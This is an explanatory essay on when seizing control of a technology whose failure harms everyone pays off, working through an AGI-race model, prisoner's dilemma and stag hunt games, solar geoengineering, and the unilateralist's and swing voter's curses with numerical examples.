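# Does Seizing Control of a Technology Pay When Everyone Shares Its Outcome?

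## What counts as control, a shared outcome and a benefit

Some technologies can fail in ways that harm everyone, including people who had no part in building them. An engineered virus that escapes from a laboratory is one example, and many researchers fear that a very capable AI system could be another. States and companies that work on such technologies often argue that if they hold back, a rival will develop them first. Economists, philosophers and policy researchers have tried to work out when that is a good reason to continue. This is difficult partly because an actor can prefer controlling the technology to leaving it with a rival and still consistently wish that nobody had built it.

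Scientists faced this problem with the atomic bomb. In August 1939 Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to raise the possibility that Germany could build one. The American Museum of Natural History's *The Manhattan Project* records his later view that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail, a remark that Time traces to a 1947 Newsweek article. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the bomb project because he feared a German bomb. In an interview held by the National Security Archive at George Washington University, he says he learned towards the end of 1944 that Germany had abandoned its project. He resigned and went back to England. By their own accounts, both men based their judgment on what Germany would have done, rather than on a new estimate of how dangerous the bomb was.

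### Shared outcomes

A shared-outcome technology is one whose worst failure harms all parties, whoever built or used it. Most dangerous or expensive things harm only some of the parties. An artillery shell harms the people it lands on, and the army that fires it stays safe unless somebody fires back. A new drug that fails its trials costs its investors their money.

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), the economist David Tan models a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people across all kinds of mental work. Tan contrasts this with a failed investment in standard models of research races, where the leader can lose no more than the money already spent. An AGI that pursued goals its makers did not intend could cause a greater loss, and the party that came second would suffer as much as the party that built it.

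Nuclear deterrence is more like the artillery shell than the weapons' power suggests. In Tan's comparison, a state that holds its fire survives if its adversary does too, so fear of retaliation gives each side a reason to wait. Waiting does not protect anyone this way from a shared-outcome technology, because a rival's failure does as much damage as one's own.

Other models share this feature. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, subtracts the same amount from two countries' payoffs if AGI arrives after either of them has rushed. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises an earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which a disaster reduces every firm's payoff to zero. Equal harm is a simplification, and Tan concedes that real actors probably differ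 in their exposure, but the definition requires only that everyone is harmed.

Models also differ on when the danger arises. In Tan's model, it arises when the technology is deployed. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), which models two competing firms, it comes from developing the technology further, and a firm that stops can keep earning from what it has already built. A ban on use would remove the danger in Tan's model but would come too late in *Racing to Ruin*.

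### Control

People use "control" to mean at least three different things, one of which is being first. The United States built the first atomic bomb in 1945, but that did not prevent the Soviet Union from testing its own in 1949.

Control in the stricter sense is the power to decide alone whether, when and how to use a technology. A company in second place has this power over its own product, while the leading company lacks it if a government must approve each release.

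Exclusive control adds the power to prevent others from using the technology, and it is much harder to get. Only an actor with exclusive control can stop the technology by refraining, because when any other actor refrains, the decision is left to those who remain.

Tan's model largely treats being first as exclusive control, because it assumes that the first party to achieve a working AGI will dominate the other in every domain. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) leaves this open by using a "winner's advantage" that runs from 0, where coming first brings no advantage, to 1, where the winner takes everything. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) doubts that a lead would turn into dominance, even if AI systems began to improve one another rapidly. Rivals can close much of the gap by stealing a model or training their own on its outputs. If that is right, a winner could bear all the burdens of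 a race and still face the risk from everyone behind it.

Writers on AI also use "loss of control" to mean that a system's operators can no longer direct it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) warns that losing control of a system more capable than national militaries would leave the state that built it, and all of humanity, extremely vulnerable. This kind of loss is a failure of the technology, and a government could have exclusive control in the political sense until it happened.

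### Benefit and its baselines

Tan uses four quantities to describe what is at stake for one actor. V is the prize, the private gain to the controller if the technology works safely. D is the disaster cost, the loss each party suffers if it fails. I is the investment cost of deploying it, and π is the probability that it works safely in a given actor's hands.

To combine them, economists use expected value: multiply each possible result by its probability and add up the products. For an actor that deploys the technology and keeps the whole prize, this gives

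πV − (1 − π)D − I.

As an invented example, let V be 100, D be 400, I be 10 and π be 0.8. The expected value is 80 − 80 − 10, or −10. An ordinary invention with the same odds and no disaster loss would have an expected value of 70.

A figure of −10 does not settle whether taking control pays. The benefit of control is the difference between that figure and the baseline, which is what the actor could expect if it did not take control. Three baselines matter:

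- Nobody builds the technology. The actor's payoff is zero, so taking control makes it 10 worse off.
- A rival controls it. Suppose the rival is exactly as safe and keeps the whole prize. The actor then gets no gain and still runs a one-in-five risk of losing 400, an expected value of −80. Control is worth 70.
- Control is shared. If two parties split the prize and the investment and nothing else changes, each can expect −45, and sole control is worth 35. If the need to agree forces more testing and raises π to 0.95, each can expect 22.5, and sole control leaves the actor 32.5 worse off.

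A party can therefore prefer control and still regret the technology, since −10 is better than −80 but worse than zero. Sharing control is also different from sharing the prize. Tan discusses a "windfall clause", an agreement to redistribute the winner's gains, under which one party could still make every decision.

A baseline is a claim about what other people would do, and actors can get it wrong, as Einstein came to believe he had. They can also use more than one at once. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or places it in the hands of authoritarian powers. The first would happen if nobody built AI, and the second if a rival did. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei described the company's founding aim as reducing the overall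 risk from AI below what it would be if Anthropic did not exist. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took the rival's progress as given when he said in September 2026 that "we can't pause" because China will not, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

A model's assumptions can fix the baseline. Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one country is certain to develop AGI, so their model can compare a rushed race with a careful one but cannot show whether either country would rather have no AGI at all.

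The result also depends on how much an actor minds losing. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model includes a measure of "enmity", from 0 to 1, of how bad a firm considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster. A firm that rates the two as equally bad has a reason to take almost any gamble, since even a small chance of winning without a disaster is better than certain defeat. The result would look different to a planner who cared about both parties in a two-party race, since, as Tan notes, adding up their losses would count D twice.

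### Knowledge of the danger, skill and knowledge of rivals

An actor may claim that it should be the one to control a technology because it "understands the risk". This could mean that it has better information about how likely the technology is to fail, or that it has more skill at making failure less likely.

Tan's model gives skill a simple form. The probability of safety rises with the time spent on safety research according to

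π = 1 − e^(−λτ),

where τ is the research time and λ is the rate at which the team learns. With λ at 0.5 per year, one year of work gives a 39% chance of safety and three years give 78%. A team that learns twice as fast reaches 63% in the first year. Each extra year adds less than the one before.

Information about risk would be an accurate estimate of π, whatever its value. A team might know that its system has a one-in-five chance of failing but not know how to reduce it. Another might run a careful laboratory but badly overrate its own safety. Information and skill also support different arguments for taking control. An actor with better information could try sharing it, since a warning that persuades its rivals may do as much good as taking the technology from them. Skill is harder to transfer because it depends on people, habits and equipment, so a skilled actor has a stronger case for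 doing the work itself.

Knowing how far rivals have got is separate from both. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman compare firms that know nobody's capability, firms that know only their own, and firms that know everyone's. These conditions don't concern how dangerous the technology is. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms know exactly how the hazard grows with the level of technology but may still learn late what their competitor has done.

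### Two games

When each side's best choice depends on what the other does, expected value alone is not enough, so researchers use game theory. Its basic tool is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own, though the outcome can still be bad for all of them.

The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) opens with a version in which a prosecutor questions two suspects separately and offers each a deal for confessing. The table below has the same structure, with the first party's payoff first. "Cooperate" means staying silent and "defect" means confessing.

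| | Second party cooperates | Second party defects |
|---|---|---|
| First party cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| First party defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first party does better by defecting whatever the second does. It gets 4 rather than 3 if the second cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the second defects. The same is true for the second party, so both defect and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both cooperated. Trust does not help, because a party certain that the other would cooperate would still gain by defecting.

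The stag hunt takes its name from a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. The encyclopedia gives these payoffs:

| | Second hunter goes for stag | Second hunter goes for hare |
|---|---|---|
| First hunter goes for stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| First hunter goes for hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Each hunter does best by hunting whatever they expect the other to hunt, so both hunting stag and both hunting hare are Nash equilibria. Both hunters prefer the stag, but doubt about whether the other will join in keeps them from it. With these payoffs, hunting stag is the better bet only if the other hunter's chance of joining in is above three in four. At even odds, stag has an expected value of 2, while hare gives a certain 3.

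Parties in a prisoner's dilemma need something that changes the payoffs, such as a penalty for defecting, whereas those in a stag hunt need assurance that the others will cooperate, which inspections might supply. Abraham and colleagues find that a race to AGI could take either form, depending on how the advantage of being first compares with the harm everyone would share.

### What each kind of evidence can show

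Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have complete information and see the same risks and rewards, and they list both assumptions among those that later work might relax. Their model shows what follows if its assumptions hold, but other kinds of evidence are needed to judge whether real governments resemble its players.

Experiments show what people do when researchers set the payoffs, but no laboratory can stage a real catastrophe, and the results need careful reading. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of RAND had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times, and the pair did not settle into constant defection. John Nash replied that this did not show defection to be irrational in a single play. A hundred linked rounds are a different game because each player can reward or punish the other's earlier moves.

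Historical cases have real stakes, and researchers can learn from the records whether an actor was right about its rival, as in Rotblat's case. But each case happens only once, so nobody can observe how the 1940s would have gone without Einstein's letter. The conduct of today's AI developers is the most direct evidence about AI, but also the hardest to interpret. Public statements show which baseline a company or government says it is using, but not whether that baseline is correct. A company that profits from building AI has an obvious interest in the belief that somebody else would build it anyway.

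## What control is worth to one actor when everyone bears the failure

We can use Tan's payoffs to calculate how much the case for taking control depends on what a rival would do. Tan first published the model in *The Suicide Region* in December 2025 and revised it the following May. In the model, two countries can deploy the technology. The first to deploy it is the leader, and the other is the follower. S is the follower's share of the prize, from 0 to 1. The prize V, disaster cost D, investment cost I and safety probability π are as before.

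The leader can expect

(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

and the follower can expect

SπV − (1 − π)D.

The same π appears in both lines because only the leader's system is running. The follower saves the investment cost but has no protection against the leader's mistakes.

Tan expects S to be close to zero for AGI. With S at zero, an actor can compare leading, where its own safety probability π_self applies, with following, where the rival's π_rival applies. Subtracting the second payoff from the first gives the value of control against a rival's control:

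π_self·V − I + D(π_self − π_rival).

The part before the last plus sign is what Tan calls the economic profit, which is what the actor would expect to earn if a failure lost it only its investment. The rest is the value of changing the chance of disaster by having the actor control the technology instead of its rival. This part is positive when the actor is safer than its rival, and Tan calls it the saviour premium. It becomes a penalty if the rival is safer.

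### Why the disaster can drop out

If the two are equally safe, the formula multiplies D by zero. Suppose V is 10, I is 1 and both have a safety probability of 0.8. With D at 100, leading is worth −13 and following −20, so leading is better by 7. With D at 1,000, leading is worth −193 and following −200, and the difference is still 7. Failure would be far worse in the second case, but the actor has no more reason to stand aside, because doing so would not reduce the danger.

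In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, Tan puts the payoff from waiting at about zero, so the whole expected loss from a disaster counts against striking first. With D at 100 and the other numbers unchanged, waiting is better, because it would be worth 0 and a first strike would be worth −13.

The cancellation also depends on the rival being certain to deploy, because Tan defines the follower's payoff only for the case in which the other country has gone ahead. Let q be the probability that the rival deploys if the actor does not. With D at 100, standing aside is worth −20q, so leading, at −13, is better only if q is above 0.65. With D at 1,000, q has to be above 0.965. So once the actor has any doubt about its rival, a larger disaster strengthens the case for restraint, and less doubt is needed to make standing aside the better choice. Rotblat's departure from the bomb project fits this version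 of the model better than Tan's own, because the change was in his estimate of q.

### When the less safe actor takes over

In this example, V is still 10, D is 100 and I is 1, and the rival will again certainly deploy if the actor does not. The actor's safety probability is 0.9 and the rival's is 0.8. The actor's expected payoff is 9 − 10 − 1 = −2 if it leads and −20 if it follows. Control is therefore worth 18, of which 8 is economic profit and 10 is the saviour premium. The actor would still be better off if nobody built the technology, because its payoff would then be zero.

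If the actor has a 0.7 chance of avoiding disaster and the rival has a 0.9 chance, leading is worth 7 − 30 − 1, or −24, and following is worth −10. The actor loses 14 by seizing control, even though it takes the whole prize if things go well. Seizing control raises the chance of disaster from 10% to 30%, and a prize of 10 is too small to make up for that.

Setting the value of control to zero gives the lowest safety probability at which taking over from a rival pays:

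π_self = (I + D·π_rival) / (V + D).

Against a rival whose safety probability is 0.9, this threshold is 91/110, or about 0.83, so the actor can be roughly seven percentage points less safe than its rival and still gain. If the alternative is that nobody builds the technology, leading has to be worth more than zero, which requires a safety probability above (I + D)/(V + D), or about 0.92. Between 0.83 and 0.92, the actor should take control from this rival, but it would be better off if neither of them could build the technology.

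In part of that range, taking control helps the actor but hurts everyone else. If an actor with a 0.85 chance of avoiding disaster takes over from a rival with a 0.9 chance, its own payoff rises from −10 to −7.5. The rival's payoff falls from −2 to −15, and people with no stake in the prize face a 15% chance of disaster instead of 10%. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) finds a similar imbalance among AI companies. Each company counts only its own share of the common hazard, but it keeps the full gain from moving sooner and improves its odds of winning.

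As the disaster grows, an actor that is less safe than its rival is less likely to gain from taking control. If the rival's chance of avoiding disaster is 0.9 and D is 1,000, the actor gains only if its own chance is less than one percentage point lower. With D at only 10, its chance can be 40 points lower. A severe shared disaster therefore gives a less safe actor a strong selfish reason to leave the technology alone, if it knows it is less safe.

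For an actor with no interest in the prize, V is zero, so control is worth the saviour premium minus the investment cost. If D is 100, being just over one point safer than the rival is enough to make control worthwhile. So a group that cares only about preventing a disaster may want control as much as one that wants to get rich, and will want it more as its estimate of D rises.

### What it is worth to know the risk

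So far the two actors have differed in how safely they can run the technology. Suppose instead that they are equally skilled and nobody knows whether the technology can work safely. There is a 20% chance that it is unsafe no matter who runs it, and otherwise it is safe whoever runs it. Let I be zero, and keep V at 10 and D at 100. The actor is ahead and can deploy first if it wants to.

Deploying without a test has an expected value of −12, from an expected gain of 8 and an expected loss of 20, so an actor with exclusive control would refrain and get zero. With a perfect test, the actor would deploy only when the result was good, which happens four times in five and earns 10. The test raises its expected payoff from zero to 8, so the test is worth 8.

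The same test is worthless if a rival deploys whenever the actor refrains, because knowing the risk helps only when refraining can prevent the disaster. Without the test, the actor deploys because its expected payoff is −12, compared with −20 if the rival deploys first. With the test, it still deploys and gets 10 when the result is good. When the result is bad, it loses 100 whether it deploys or the rival does, so its expected payoff is still −12.

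The result changes again if the rival accepts the test and holds back after a bad result.

| What the rival does | Actor's payoff without the test | Actor's payoff with the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot deploy (exclusive control) | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Deploys whenever the actor refrains | −12 | −12 | 0 |
| Deploys if the actor refrains, unless the test shows danger | −12 | 8 | 20 |

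The test is worth more to an actor with a persuadable rival than to one with exclusive control, because the first actor starts from a worse position. Even a 50% chance of persuading the rival makes the test worth 10. If persuasion is certain to work, exclusive control adds nothing, since the actor can expect 8 without it. So if an actor says it needs control because it understands the danger better than others, it has to explain why it could not show them what it knows.

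A rival with the same payoffs and the same 20% risk estimate would also prefer that nobody deployed. A rival would deploy only if it put the risk below about 9%, minded a disaster less, or expected the actor to change its mind. Evidence can correct an optimistic risk estimate, but it does much less to deter a rival that doesn't care about a disaster, or one that believes the evidence but distrusts whoever controls the technology.

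Even a rival that fully believes a warning may speed up. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that can publish verified evidence of a dangerous capability. The evidence leads the rival to expect more harm to itself from rushing. But dangerous capabilities are more common in advanced projects, so the warning also suggests that the sender is further ahead than the rival had thought. As an invented example, suppose that starting its next project early gives the rival a benefit of 10 if the sender is well advanced and 2 if it is not. Rushing subtracts 3 from that benefit, and the confirmed danger subtracts another 3. The rival then gains 4 by rushing against an advanced sender and loses 4 by rushing against any other, so it rushes if it thinks the sender is probably advanced. Ding assumes that the rival can still catch up, and the same news would discourage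 a rival that could not.

The laboratory also has a reason to warn others, because an accident would hurt it too. If a lower chance of an accident is its only reward, it will warn only when the protective work that follows reduces the risk by more than the rival's haste adds. Ding concludes that such voluntary warnings make an accident less likely overall. A subsidy for warnings can undo this, because a laboratory might then publish for the money even when the rival's response makes an accident more likely.

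Someone deciding alone can ignore free information, so it cannot leave them worse off. This is no longer guaranteed when others respond to what an actor knows. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of games with a first-mover advantage, in which the second mover is worse off because they see the first move.

Testing also takes time, which the table leaves out. In Bai (2022), *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption*, two players can each privately study whether a risky action is worthwhile, and whoever takes it first gets a higher payoff. If both start out fairly optimistic, there is an equilibrium in which they decide immediately without studying, even when the information is free, because a player who takes time to learn could lose first place. Unlike the follower in Tan's model, though, a player in Bai's model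 can avoid a loss by staying out.

Most real leaders have partial control, because they can hold back for a while, but only until a rival catches up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop while the level of capability that counts as safe rises steadily. In one pattern of behaviour it studies, the leading firm races to a chosen distance beyond the safe level, then pauses until either the safe level or its rival catches up.

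Tan's formula for safety research gives a rough estimate of what such a pause could be worth. In the earlier example, three years of work gave a safety probability of about 0.78. At that probability, with I back at 1, leading is worth about −15.5. A fourth year raises the probability to 0.86 and the value of leading to about −5.9, a gain of about 9.6, which is almost as much as the entire prize.

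### When actors want different things

In all these examples both sides want the technology to work and differ only over whether it will. Solar geoengineering, which means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, is a contrast. One method is to spread fine particles in the upper atmosphere. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo did this naturally and lowered the average surface temperature by about 0.5 °C for a year or two. *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2015) cites a rough cost for solar geoengineering of eight billion dollars a year, which a determined country with a medium-sized economy could pay alone.

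Weitzman calls the problem a "free-driver" externality. Unlike a free rider, who leaves others to pay for something everybody wants, a free driver can cheaply give everybody an amount that only it wants. In the model, each country has a preferred level of cooling and loses something for every unit the total is above or below that level. Countries can add cooling but cannot take it away, so the total ends up at the highest level any of them prefers.

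Suppose that five countries of equal size want 0, 1, 2, 3 and 6 units of cooling, and the last one sets the level at 6. Weitzman suggests treating a unit too much as three times as bad as a unit too little, so let the loss be 0.75 for each unit too much and 0.25 for each unit too little. The five countries' losses then add up to 13.5, compared with 3 if nobody had cooled the planet. The country that wants 6 units loses nothing when it has control and would have lost 1.5 with no cooling, so control is worth 1.5 to it.

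The countries already know what they want, so better information about the danger would not settle this dispute. Weitzman proposes a vote in which any increase in cooling needs the support of three quarters of the world's population. In the example, four of the five countries would support a first unit of cooling but only three would support a second, so cooling would stop at 1 and the total loss would be 2.75. The free driver would lose 1.25 by giving up control for a vote.

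Weitzman's result relies on cooling being hard to reverse. Parker, Horton and Keith (2018), in *Stopping solar geoengineering through technical means*, discuss how a country might reverse it by adding something that warms the planet or by neutralising the cooling particles. They suggest that this "counter-geoengineering" might deter a country from acting alone but could also be politically destabilising.

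Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz (2019), in *Strategic implications of counter-geoengineering*, work out what it would do to the free driver. Their model has two countries, each of which pays for its own intervention and loses more the further the temperature ends up from its preference. In one of their cases, country A wants 2.8 °C of cooling and country B wants 1.2 °C. With the cost parameter set at 1, their equations give these payoffs, where numbers closer to zero are better:

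| Arrangement | Total cooling | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody intervenes | 0 °C | −7.84 | −1.44 |
| A leaves the decision to B | 0.80 °C | −4.00 | −0.48 |
| A cools and B cannot reverse it | 1.87 °C | −2.61 | −0.44 |
| A cools and B warms | 1.60 °C | −4.32 | −0.48 |
| They choose together and split the work | 1.78 °C | −1.44 | −0.73 |

Being able to cool leaves A 5.23 better off than no intervention would if B cannot respond, and 3.52 better off if B can. Compared with leaving the decision to B, A gains 1.39 from cooling if B cannot respond but loses 0.32 if B can. In the latter case, the two countries spend resources pushing the temperature in opposite directions. Being able to respond also leaves B slightly worse off.

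Heyen and colleagues show that whenever the countries disagree enough for B to use counter-geoengineering, having that option available makes the driver worse off if the countries do not cooperate. It can also make the driver more willing to bargain. In this example, A would prefer joint control even to unopposed control because B would share the cost, but B would refuse. When the countries disagree more, the threat of a costly clash can lead them to agree, though sometimes they agree to do nothing.

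Neither kind of counter-geoengineering existed when they wrote. *Counter-Geoengineering* (2024) disputes Weitzman's assumption that counter-geoengineering would be difficult, and suggests that countries might manage it briefly by releasing methane, though natural gas production would fall by 25%. If so, Weitzman's free driver has much less control than the low price of cooling suggests.

### How much depends on Tan's assumptions

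Tan's assumption that both actors would lose equally in a disaster matters little here, because the only loss in the formula for the value of control is the actor's own. If the actor would lose 100 and its rival 50, the actor still multiplies 100 by the gap in safety, and the product is still zero when there is no gap.

Leading is worth less if the country that causes a disaster loses more than the other. An engineered virus, for example, might do most harm near the laboratory it escaped from. Suppose that both sides have a safety probability of 0.8, and that in a failure the country responsible loses 120 and the other loses 80. Leading is now worth −17 and following −16, so leading no longer has its advantage of 7. A law could have the same effect. Tan proposes that whoever deploys the technology should put up money in advance and forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate,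 because nobody could collect a fine after a global catastrophe. In the model, this works as an extra loss that only the leader suffers if the technology fails. An extra loss of 35 would remove the advantage in the original example. The extra loss would have to be 2D, or 200, to make the leader give full weight to both countries' losses, and Tan accepts that no company or state could post twice the cost of a global disaster.

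The assumption that the winner takes everything is easier to doubt. If the follower gets a quarter of the prize, the advantage of leading between equally safe countries falls from 7 to 3. If they split the prize evenly, leading is worse than following by the investment cost of 1. The follower's share would be larger if *Against racing to AGI* is right that a lead may not bring dominance. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* finds that a smaller winner's advantage makes a mutual pause easier to sustain. But sharing the prize does not change the saviour premium. An actor with 0.9 facing a rival with 0.8 would still value control at 9.5 if the two had agreed to split the prize evenly, because it wants control almost entirely out of fear of the rival's mistakes.

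The payoffs also leave out a reason to seize control. Tan expects the winner of an AGI race to dominate the loser, yet the follower's payoff after a rival's safe victory is zero, the same as if nobody had built AGI. A country that feared domination would give that outcome a negative payoff. In the example where the actor's safety is 0.7 and the rival's is 0.9, a payoff of about −16 is enough to make seizing control worthwhile. If the actor considers a rival's victory as bad as the disaster, following is worth −100 however careful the rival is. Arguments for control that rest on a rival government's character depend on this negative payoff, and they can succeed even when that government would run the technology more safely.

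Finally, the calculations treat π as known, but each actor has only its own estimate. With D at 100, every percentage point of error about the rival's safety changes the apparent value of control by 1, so an error of seven points is as large as the entire economic profit between equally safe countries. Estimates for AI are much less precise than that. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* assumes a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing, and cites a survey of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Those estimates are for the technology as a whole, while the saviour premium requires a comparison between two particular developers. Tan calls the safety probabilities behind the premium "perceived", and the model allows both sides to see themselves as the safer one. If each puts its own safety at 0.9 and the other's at 0.8, both will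 value control at 18, even though at least one of them must be wrong about who is safer.

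## Why the actor who acts alone may be the one who misjudges the risk

When two rivals each believe they are the safer one, the one that takes control may be the more mistaken one. Suppose any of several actors can go ahead with a risky project alone, and each does so if it thinks the project is worthwhile. The most optimistic actor then decides for everybody, and its optimism may come from a mistake. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. They show that it can affect a group whose members all mean well and have no bias towards acting.

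### How the curse works

In their model, each of several actors can undertake some initiative, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. The initiative has the same value for the common good whoever undertakes it, and every actor wants to go ahead only if that value is above zero. Nobody knows the true value, so each actor estimates it with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The errors are independent, and each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low.

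Let the true value be −1, so that the initiative is harmful, and let the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. An actor wrongly judges the initiative to be good if its error is above 1, which happens about 16% of the time. If p is the probability of this mistake, the probability that at least one of N actors makes it is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With five actors, the chance that all of them judge correctly is 0.84 to the power of five, or 42%, so at least one acts 58% of the time. With ten actors, at least one acts just over 82% of the time.

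The group rarely misses out on a good initiative. If the true value is +1, each actor has a 16% chance of wrongly rejecting it, but the group misses out only if all five do so, which happens about once in 10,000 times. This result depends on the actors' errors being independent. If all five relied on the same flawed report, they would make the same mistake, and the chance of a harmful action would stay at 16%.

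Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a grazier who imported a dozen or two rabbits from England to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same. Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Economists call a similar problem in auctions the winner's curse. If several companies bid for the right to drill in one place, the oil is worth about the same to all of them, but their estimates differ. The company with the highest estimate usually wins, and that estimate is probably too high. With the bell-curve errors above, the highest of five estimates is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the true value, and the highest of ten is 1.54 above. A bidder can protect itself by basing its bid on what the oil is likely to be worth if every other company has valued it lower.

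The curse also works in reverse when any one actor can block an initiative, as each permanent member of the UN Security Council can with its veto. If each of five actors can block something worth +1, at least one will 58% of the time. Giving everyone a veto over a technology would therefore make harmful uses less likely to go ahead but beneficial ones more likely to be blocked.

### Ways to lift the curse

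Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which well-meaning actors in this position should become less willing to act alone, or to block something alone, until the group as a whole no longer does either too often. They suggest three ways to do this.

The actors can share their evidence and reasoning, but only if they know who the others are and have time to talk. They may still disagree after hearing the same evidence. Sharing can also be dangerous if the information is itself hazardous, such as a method for making a virus more contagious.

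Actors who cannot talk to each other can each discount their own estimates, as a careful bidder does in an auction. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the threshold an estimate should reach before an actor goes ahead, assuming that the true values of initiatives follow the same bell curve as the errors, centred on zero. The threshold is 0.54 with two actors and 1 with four. If four actors use that threshold, the chance that at least one of them undertakes an initiative worth −1 falls from 50% to 9%, while the chance for an initiative worth +1 is still about 94%. To find the threshold, though, an actor has to know how many others there are, how large their errors tend to be and how common good initiatives are. The others also have to use the same threshold.

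The remaining approach is to defer to the group while keeping one's own opinion, or in their phrase, "comply in action, defy in thought". The actors might follow existing laws, hold a vote, or go ahead only if they believe a vote would succeed. An imagined vote needs no communication, but an actor has to guess the others' views reasonably well. Actors can also set up a new procedure, as microbiologists did in 1974, when a large group in the United States agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The pause held until attendees at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

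The model gives these probabilities for five actors, where the harmful initiative is worth −1 and the good one +1:

| Decision rule | Harmful initiative goes ahead | Good initiative does not |
|---|---|---|
| Any one actor can go ahead | 58% | 0.01% |
| Any one actor can block | 0.01% | 58% |
| One actor, agreed on beforehand, decides | 16% | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |
| The actors average their estimates | 1% | 1% |

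Exclusive control resembles the third row. Putting one actor in charge lifts the curse even if the group picks that actor arbitrarily. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of letting the tallest decide. But an actor that gets control by being the most eager has not been picked arbitrarily. If the most optimistic of the five takes control, the harmful initiative goes ahead 58% of the time, the same as with nobody in charge.

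Laws and votes have weaknesses too. If every country follows its own law, the country most optimistic about a technology will probably be the one to allow it. A vote among those able to build the technology may also favour building it, because people who thought it too dangerous will not have developed the ability to build it.

### When a less informed actor should stand aside

Even an actor with a sound opinion can do harm by overriding a better one. *The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1995) examines this problem in elections. In its example, voters choose between the status quo and a new policy whose cost may be high or low. Every voter prefers the status quo if the cost is high and the new policy if it is low. At least one voter knows the cost, but nobody knows how many do. The others know only that the cost is 90% likely to be high.

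It might seem obvious that the uninformed should vote for the status quo. But a vote matters only if it changes the result, which leads to a different answer:

1. Suppose that all the uninformed vote for the status quo. The new policy then gets votes only if informed voters know that the cost is low. An uninformed vote can change the result only in that case, so it should go to the new policy.
2. Suppose instead that all the uninformed vote for the new policy. Now the status quo gets votes only if the cost is high, so an uninformed vote that could change the result should go to the status quo.
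3. Suppose that all the uninformed abstain. The informed voters decide, and they choose correctly. If one uninformed voter votes after all, this affects the result only if there is exactly one informed voter and the two disagree. A coin toss then settles the tie and may give the wrong answer.

With one informed voter, an uninformed voter who supports the status quo will disagree with the informed one 10% of the time, and so cause the wrong result 5% of the time. The uninformed voter can remove that risk by abstaining, even though they are 90% sure which option is better. Bahar Leventoglu found an error in the proof of the general result, and Fey and Kim (2000) corrected it in a comment. Voters in *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (2009) adjusted for the curse, but not completely.

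Most actors have useful but imperfect information. Suppose a technology is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Actor A judges correctly which it is 80% of the time, actor B does so 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. A is right and B wrong 8% of the time, while B is right and A wrong 18% of the time. So when they disagree, A is right only about 31% of the time. A has good judgement, but would usually make things worse by overriding B.

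An actor's knowledge relative to that of the others is therefore what matters. *Empirical Evidence of Strategic Voter Abstention* (McMurray, 2010) describes a voting model with many levels of expertise, in which people vote only if their expertise is above a certain level. That level depends on how well informed everyone else is, so the same person might vote in one state and abstain in another. McMurray found this pattern in US survey data. People who ranked higher in their state for education, age, income or political knowledge were more likely to vote, and after allowing for rank, their absolute level made no significant difference. Education, age and income are only rough measures of what someone knows about an election.

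By the same reasoning, a less informed actor should leave control to a better-informed one if they want the same thing and the better-informed actor will use what it knows. This changes when others have goals of their own. In one of Feddersen and Pesendorfer's examples, 36% of voters always support one candidate, 28% always support the other, and the remaining 36% want whichever is better, though only a tenth of these know which it is. In a large electorate, about a quarter of the uninformed should vote for the candidate with fewer loyal supporters, to offset the imbalance, and the rest should abstain. Similarly, an actor might need to oppose a rival that cares only about the prize so that a better-informed third party can decide.

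The advice also changes when one mistake is much worse than the other, whereas Feddersen and Pesendorfer treat both as equally bad. Suppose the prize is 10, a disaster means a loss of 100 and investment is free. Deploying the technology is worthwhile only if the chance that it is safe is above 91%. If B judges it safe, the chance is 90%, which rises to 97% if A agrees and falls to 69% if A objects. Deployment is therefore worthwhile only if both judge it safe. So A has good reason to want the power to stop B, even though B knows more, but should not want the power to deploy when B objects.

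### Objections to the curse

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the original result holds only if the actors are irrational, a condition people often overlook. A rational actor would see that its decision matters only if nobody else acts, and would treat the others' restraint as evidence against acting.

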